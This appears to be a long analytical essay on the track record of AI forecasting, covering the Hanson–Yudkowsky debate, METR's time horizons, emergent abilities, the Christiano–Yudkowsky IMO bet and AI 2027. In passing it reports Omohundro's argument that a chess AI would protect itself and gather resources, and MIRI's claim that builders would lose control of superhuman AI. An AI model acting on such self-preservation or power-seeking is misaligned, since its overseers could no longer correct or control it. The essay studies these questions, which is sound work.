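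That verdict is a little generous to Hanson. He also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he expected AIs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. His successful predictions were about how industries develop, and economists have many past cases of that to study. Yudkowsky's theory did better on Cyc, where the question was what a mind needs, and neither man foresaw language models. Hanson also reasoned from theory for much of the debate, so his better overall record is evidence for tested theories more than against theory in general.

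Yudkowsky gave his own explanation for the failed prediction in a 2021 conversation recorded by Ngo and Yudkowsky. He applied what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which holds that a project usually fails at some dull early point, before it reaches the interesting problem people worried about. A start-up may plan for serving a million users, for example, and then fail because it can't hire enough programmers. In 2008 he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was the most interesting way for AI to advance quickly and his best answer to Hanson. He overlooked the duller possibility that Hanson's objections could fail sooner because developers simply used far more computing power. He partly blamed his audience, whose sympathy for Hanson had led him to think about how to persuade them instead of how reality might differ from his own view in either direction.

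On this account, Yudkowsky had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". His claims about self-improvement might be true, but something else happened first. Ngo rejected this distinction. He thought the argument was incorrect because its unstated premise, that it would stay relevant, had proved false. If people had been told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, he argued, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the future, even without knowing what the revolution would be. The chance of another such surprise should now weaken confidence in Yudkowsky's newer claims about consequentialism.

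Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution was quite possible, but he thought that counting on it to bring one particular benefit was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball had matched. He put the chance that a surprise would save humanity below 10 per cent, mainly because people seemed so unprepared to use one. Ngo is right about forecasts, because a prediction about AI includes the claim that its subject will matter. But surprise alone is also no reason for optimism, as Yudkowsky argued, since the revolution he missed brought powerful AI sooner.

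### Forecasts that came close

Moravec's 1988 prediction of strong AI by 2010 failed, but his forecast ten years later was more accurate. He estimated that the human retina processes a million small patches of an image ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions to process each patch once, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he scaled up the estimate and rounded it to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. In 2022, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could perform nearly that many operations a second, and conversational AI spread that same year.

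The match is partly luck, because Moravec's figure is for running a mind, not for training one. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a computer of that speed would need more than 6,000 years to perform them. Moravec got his date from the trend in computer prices and used theory only for the assumption that machines would become capable once they had roughly a brain's worth of computing.

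Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and gave 2028 as the mean of his distribution. People still disagree about whether AI has reached that level, but he seems to have had the right decade. Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined intelligence mathematically, as an agent's average success across all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. That theory does not predict when AI will reach a given level. His forecast relied on the growth of computing and on a hope that neuroscience would soon reveal how the brain works. Computing kept growing, but the networks that succeeded drew little on the neuroscience of those years.

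### What studies of past predictions found

Many forecasters, unlike Legg, were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues studied a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave dates. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding those after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among everyone else. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Psychologists would expect roughly this, because experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right.

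Experts tend to forecast better when they build a simple model and rely on it, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did. Nine volunteers assessed 172 predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues consider that impressive for such specific claims and credit his extension of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil's own review rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, which suggests that his model is more trustworthy than his judgement.

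They also distinguish problems that yield to steady work from those that need a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since the nineteenth century.

Armstrong and colleagues assess arguments from theory by looking for hidden assumptions. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that machines cannot match the human mind. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove, and Lucas held that people can see the truth of such statements. But he assumed that a working program resembles a consistent system that instantly derives everything it can prove. Real programs make mistakes and run out of time, as people do. "No free lunch" theorems have a similar weakness as arguments against AI. They imply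 that no learning method beats all others on every conceivable problem, but they do not rule out a machine that outperforms people on every problem people ever meet.

The same test applies to warnings about AI. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI built only to play chess would protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues think he makes a strong case that this could happen, but that he would need further assumptions to show that it very likely will.

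Gödel's theorem, the theorems in *Perceptrons*, the limit on overfitting and LeCun's formula all hold for systems that satisfy their assumptions, but they led to false forecasts when people applied them to machines that did not. Fermi could trust his theory at Chicago because he had already measured some thirty smaller piles of graphite and uranium, whereas Lucas, Minsky and Bar-Hillel were making claims about machines that nobody had yet built.

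## Whether trends fail at the changes that matter most

Forecasts from trends also assume that whatever produced a curve will keep working in the same way. If Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil's chart is right, this assumption fails at the events people fear most, such as AI taking over AI research.

Processor speeds show that extending a trend can produce a very wrong forecast. The speed of Intel's fastest PC processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, or about 37 per cent a year. Another twenty years at that rate would have brought it to about 2,000 gigahertz. In 2024 the fastest reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. Engineers had been able to raise speeds because smaller transistors need less voltage. By the early 2000s they could not lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking current, and at a fixed voltage a faster chip runs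 hotter.

Economists call a lasting change in the process behind a series a structural break. Gregory Chow published the classic test for one in 1960. It checks whether separate lines for the years before and after a suspected date fit the data better than a single line does, by more than chance would explain. Because the test needs data from after the break, it is little use as a warning. To anticipate a break, a forecaster has to model the causes, as Lucas advised.

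### A curve that looks ordinary until late

A forecast can go just as wrong when nothing breaks. Take a quantity x that follows

x = 1 ÷ (20 − t)

where t is the time in years. The growth rate of x always equals x itself, so x grows at 5 per cent a year when it stands at 0.05 and at 100 per cent a year when it reaches 1. The rule never changes, yet x becomes infinite in year 20. Suppose that a forecaster sees only years 0 to 5 and fits an exponential.

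| Year | True value | Exponential fitted to years 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The two curves never differ by more than about 1 per cent during the five years of the fit, and few measurements of AI are that precise. If the forecaster measures x once a year with typical errors of 10 per cent, a standard test will probably not detect the bend before year 14. By then x has only about tripled, and six years remain.

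A forecaster who knows the right kind of curve may still be unable to date a jump from early data. On a plot of 1 ÷ x, the hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls by one each year and reaches zero in year 20, much as Fermi's plot reached zero at the critical layer. But with errors of 10 per cent, the data from years 0 to 5 are compatible with the line reaching zero anywhere from about year 12 to year 100. Fermi could keep measuring until his line had almost reached zero, whereas a forecaster in year 5 has to choose a curve on other grounds, and that choice largely determines the forecast.

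### The jumps disputed in 2021

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky offered several AI results as breaks in the trend, but whether they were breaks depended on what people measured. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of trend, but that the first AlphaGo was close to it. Go programs had been gaining about one "stone" of strength a year since 1980. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and one of those stones came from extra computing during play. Most of the gap opened afterwards, when DeepMind improved the system by roughly another eight stones. Christiano later said he had understated how much of the gap came before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Even so, measuring progress only by the date a program first beat a professional would have shown a much smaller jump than measuring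 the strength of its successors.

EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, came out during the conversations. Yudkowsky thought the result, if it held up, refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Shah pointed out that its scores were only 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that the useful figure was how much more practice the older programs would have needed to match it. An outside estimate put that at about four times as much.

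Christiano was not much surprised. He guessed that programs had improved on this measure about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and then fourfold again, in a field with few researchers. The record had belonged to a small academic group, not to DeepMind's well-known program MuZero. He also objected to arguments from isolated surprises. If he gives each such jump a 10 per cent chance, some will occur, and a fair test of his view must also count all the cases in which researchers made only modest progress.

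Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view requires AGI to come from mainstream research rather than "a weird corner". Christiano said it does, and that a major application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. The two could accept the same facts about Atari and still disagree about AGI, because Yudkowsky thought the last step to AGI could easily look like EfficientZero, with hardly anyone having worked on the idea since a prototype two years earlier.

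GPT-3 raised a different problem. Its error in predicting text stayed close to the trend, but some of its abilities surprised people. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions about half the time, while the full version, with 175 billion, almost always solved them. On three-digit additions, the success rate rose from under 10 per cent to 80. Yudkowsky doubted that any metric captured the change people had felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano answered that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much, so a big improvement was to be expected.

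### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the small models' results would not have predicted it. This looked like good evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since the models' abilities had changed abruptly while their text prediction improved smoothly.

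Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of the abruptness comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the score rises from 0.6 to 2.8, 11 and 35 per cent. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly with model size.

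Later results gave some support to each side. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance level on some tests until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value, and then improved, even under smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that year that a little extra training on a task makes an ability appear in smaller models. They used this to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training, based on models trained with as little as about a quarter of the compute needed.

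The jumps still matter under Schaeffer's explanation, because a customer who needs a working program cannot use one in which 90 per cent of the symbols are right. But the explanation does make the jumps easier to foresee, if forecasters find the quantity that is rising smoothly and know how it turns into success. Snell's method gives roughly a year's notice at best, because the largest training runs have been growing about four- or fivefold a year.

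### METR's time horizon

Since 2025 forecasters have argued mostly about METR's time horizon, which measures whole tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a logistic curve links the two sets of results, which amounts to

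chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (task time ÷ h)ᵇ]

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task time equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

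METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, it predicted that in under five years AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The better fit is weak evidence against a later bend, as the example of 1 ÷ (20 − t) shows.

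The curve soon steepened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the doubling time over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

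The new figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for the three earliest models. Starting from a five-hour horizon, a forecaster will predict 18 hours a year later using the trend over the longest period and 87 hours using the trend over the shortest. Both are trend forecasts, and the data do not determine which period to use.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster pace was real. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after the release of a model with an estimate of about five hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

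Explanations for the faster pace differ. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Others think the speedup should be permanent, because an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports this view. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can finish a task of several weeks can't necessarily direct a project that takes years.

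Todd also shows how little we can learn about causes from one result. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress in two months on the company's internal capability index. That could have been chance, an unusually large training run, a general skill that would keep producing gains, or AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Only the last two would mean that the trend had changed. Todd thought the first two most plausible but could not rule out any of the four.

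### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR's measurements became least precise for long tasks, where a bend in the trend would matter most. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with anything from no progress over its predecessor to a twelvefold gain. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

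Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and rough estimates, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could be wrong if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

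The tasks may also have exaggerated the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as those that take 30. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour in early 2025, so models passed through the 3-to-30-minute range at about the time horizons began growing faster. But this can't explain the rise from one hour to about twelve over the following year, a doubling roughly every 100 days.

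A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows what unit to measure ability in. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, has risen in fairly straight lines, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that both trends show the same progress on different scales, because the horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If hours of time horizon measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. That seems absurd, but equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability either, since their size depends on how Epoch AI converts benchmark scores. Whether AI is accelerating, in the sense of gaining more ability each year than the year before, therefore depends partly on a convention about how to measure ability.

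METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

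The gap may be wider still in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside those companies. He extrapolates the trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which would be about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's estimate grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about whether a jump is coming, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing only the parts that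 computers can check.

### What trend forecasters can reply

Trend forecasters don't have to assume constant growth, because growth rates can have trends too. A forecaster tracking 1 ÷ (20 − t), for example, would see its growth rate rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the first ten years. Hanson's growth modes, Christiano's shrinking doublings and the AI Futures Project's accelerating curves all allow for faster growth later. The charge that trend forecasters can only draw straight lines is therefore unfair, though the dates they get by extrapolating a changing growth rate are very uncertain.

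It also matters what a prediction of a break is based on. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that processors could not continue on their existing trend, because by 2005 a chip would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. He could foresee a break in one trend because he was following another and knew the physics that connected them. Yudkowsky has no second trend of that kind, so his theory is compatible with almost any trend before the break.

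Many predicted breaks in the trend have not happened. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a year before GPT-4 was released. In 2024 many people said that training ever larger models on text had stopped paying off, but Todd notes that Epoch AI now dates the start of a faster trend to early that year. Predictions of upward breaks have also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

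This record of false alarms justifies some scepticism about the next announcement, but less than it seems to. A forecaster who predicts every year that trends will hold will be right nearly every year but may still be wrong in the only year that matters. None of the false alarms concerned AI taking over AI research, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

A better test is to measure the supposed cause directly, as Gelsinger did with heat. For AI, that means tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how much this speeds up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early attempt, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

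## How predictions made since 2021 turned out

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet to test whose view of AI was better. They wanted an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but could not find one that would be settled soon enough. They bet instead on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems over two days.

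*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest began. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To avoid arguments, he specified in advance that this would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In those cases problem 3 would count instead.

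In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold, and Christiano conceded. His other forecast held, partly because of his rule for deciding which problem counted. In 2024 a Google system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but problem 3 counted that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The system failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither model solved it.

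The two men were playing for credibility, which they measured in bits. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. In principle, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. But neither had thought about the question for long, and Christiano agreed that observers might reasonably change their minds very little. He also suspected that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16 per cent.

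Christiano had written that if Yudkowsky won, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to perhaps 50. A win would also suggest to him that the speed of takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on gradual scaling, and it would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

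Christiano was just as clear that the Olympiad result would not test his view that progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, few people worked on it, and little money depended on it, so his view implied no particular forecast. Yudkowsky's theory of minds implied none either, and he had given his number before looking closely at the question. Because neither forecast was derived from the forecaster's theory, the result is little evidence for or against either theory.

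Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the Olympiad results weren't much evidence about AI's progress either. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, the five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In May of that year, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from another contest. The Olympiad had no problems rated between 30 and 50, where a new ability might have been visible. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, since each had only one attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

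Christiano foresaw this kind of luck in 2022, when he pointed out that an AI would get four tries and that one of the four contests would probably be easy for machines. But Epoch AI was comparing July 2025 with the months just before it. The change since 2021 was enormous, and 8 per cent looks too low even if the gold medal depended on a favourable set of problems.

### Tests and tournaments

In 2021 researchers published MATH, a test for AI made up of problems from school competitions. The best language models solved 6.9 per cent of them. The researchers plotted accuracy against model size, extended the line, and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent. That August Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and a little over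 50 per cent by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Alexander Wei, then one of his doctoral students, predicted 30 per cent for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent with 540 billion parameters, or about 5 × 10¹¹. The forecasters had expected that score three years later, and the extended line had overestimated the model size needed by a factor of more than 10²³. The line tracked how scores changed when developers made models bigger and changed little else, but Google also trained Minerva on scientific papers, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of many answers. In July 2025, the date Wei's forecast was for, he was leading the OpenAI team that won gold at the Olympiad.

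The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger experiment in 2022. Over several months, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and subject experts forecast risks to humanity and many nearer events, and tried to persuade one another. The typical superforecaster expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the typical AI expert in 2030. The institute scored the early questions in 2025. On four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy on the early questions had no clear connection with how much danger they expected in the long run.

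This result shows a difference between base rates and trend extrapolation, which people often group together as the outside view. Superforecasters typically start from base rates, and large yearly gains on hard tests had been rare. People who extended recent AI trends usually came closer, although "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" shows that a forecaster can pick the wrong trend.

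Forecasts from 2025 also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions and those of a panel of superforecasters, experts and members of the public.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
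| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

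Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still much too slow. He gives two reasons, both of which concern how he used trends. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between that trend and the slower one. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

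The forecasts for mathematical research were much further off. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The heads of AI companies, whom critics often accuse of hype, did best overall. Todd reckons anyone who took what they forecast for the next six months and expected it to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

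### Two scenarios by Kokotajlo

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he wrote year by year, with each year building on the last. In an interview with Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says reality came closer to the story than he had expected. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) compares its claims with what happened. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and later work as agents. He expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and he put the largest run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was about right. But he predicted a flood of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological systems, and chatbots that would change people's politics. The propaganda was milder than he feared, and the rest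 mostly did not happen.

The technical forecasts came largely from extending trends in computing and spending, then asking what a slightly better model could be used for. Politics has no comparable trend to extend. *AI 2027*, the more elaborate scenario of April 2025, repeats the pattern. In it, China gathers its AI laboratories into one project by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that they still compete with one another.

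*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measured quantity with the scenario and calculated how fast it was moving relative to the predicted pace. They estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5 per cent, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. But OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario at that point. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with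 $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the central path of the team's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends after about 33, covering the year 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those intervals stretch to 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75 per cent, it runs from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff by up to another year.

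*AI 2027* combines both methods, but its grade so far mostly reflects its use of trends. Its numbers for 2025 came mostly from extending curves, and its theory of self-improvement only starts to dominate the scenario in 2027. Its creators did the grading themselves, but they published their spreadsheet and marked themselves down for a scenario that most readers in 2025 considered wildly aggressive.

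### Dates that moved

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, but we can look at how forecasters revise their estimates. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that they have been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

Cotra's forecasts for transformative AI moved earlier. Her 2020 report put the median at 2052, and in August 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. In late 2023 she gave about 13 years, or roughly 2036, for a related milestone, AI that could do 99 per cent of the jobs people can do remotely. Little of the 2022 revision came from new measurements. She had decided, for example, that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, even if it could not yet do everything else. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes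 her as attributing the changes largely to further thought and discussion, and suspects that social pressure had kept her first estimate respectable. This suspicion is hard to check, but readers of the 2020 report would have done well to trust its trends in computing more than its date.

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later, then earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029, later than *AI 2027* had suggested. The team now defines this milestone as the point where a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, brought the date forward to the middle of 2028. Based on new data from METR, Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder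 would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential, that second change alone brings the date forward by log₂3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

By August 2026 the team wanted an alternative to time horizons, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed using how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times normal. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

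log₂19 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. A third approach used the growth of revenue. The full model gave similar dates whichever of the three measures the team used, which encouraged them, although the three share the rest of the model and so are not independent. Kokotajlo's overall median, after weighing everything, was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. All three assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down, and METR's report in November then pulled the team's forecasts earlier again.

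### Was there a jump?

A forecast can be wrong by decades without any break in the trend. The researchers who expected a great theorem in 2054 were surprised, but AI Impacts measures a jump against the earlier trend, not against what people expected. By that standard, there has been no large jump since 2021, though progress has been fast and has probably accelerated. The sharpest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to bring six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index. Under AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of four months, while even a moderate discontinuity requires ten years.

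Yudkowsky's side expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. In 2008 he described a jump that would take weeks or hours, not years. *The Problem* (2025), which Rob Bensinger wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI, says that human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Its best example is Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Mathematics has taken longer. A Google system reached the standard of an Olympiad silver medal in July 2024, and 26 months passed before OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium problem. That is very fast by the standard of the survey, but much slower than weeks or hours. It counts a little against Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation, but not against his 2021 estimate, which allowed up to five years between human-level AI and AI able to destroy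 the world.

World output has not completed a four-year doubling, so Christiano's test remains open. Todd reported in October 2026 that AI had not yet had a large effect on output or employment. Most forecasters had expected this. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky said that a four-year doubling "before the world ends" was likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano offered a milder version, giving a 25 per cent chance that growth would exceed 10 per cent for four years in a row before 2045, which would raise output by at least 46 per cent in total. They never agreed on terms for a bet on growth, because Yudkowsky could collect only just before the catastrophe he was predicting.

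Some of the earlier signs that Christiano told people to watch for have appeared. Revenue is stronger evidence than the valuations that Yudkowsky compared to Bitcoin's, because it comes from customers paying for work they want done. For two companies, $100 billion a year is a lot to earn before AI has taken over anything, though it is only about 0.1% of world output. This modestly favours Christiano, but his views have since changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. If it did, the slow doubling he predicted in 2018 would not have time to happen.

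### What the theory said about behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares have always been more willing to predict what a powerful AI will do than when it will arrive. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think the "one easy call" is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* is vague about timing. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away, so almost anything that happened by late 2026 would fit. The book's story about Sable can't be graded either, because it is only an example, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

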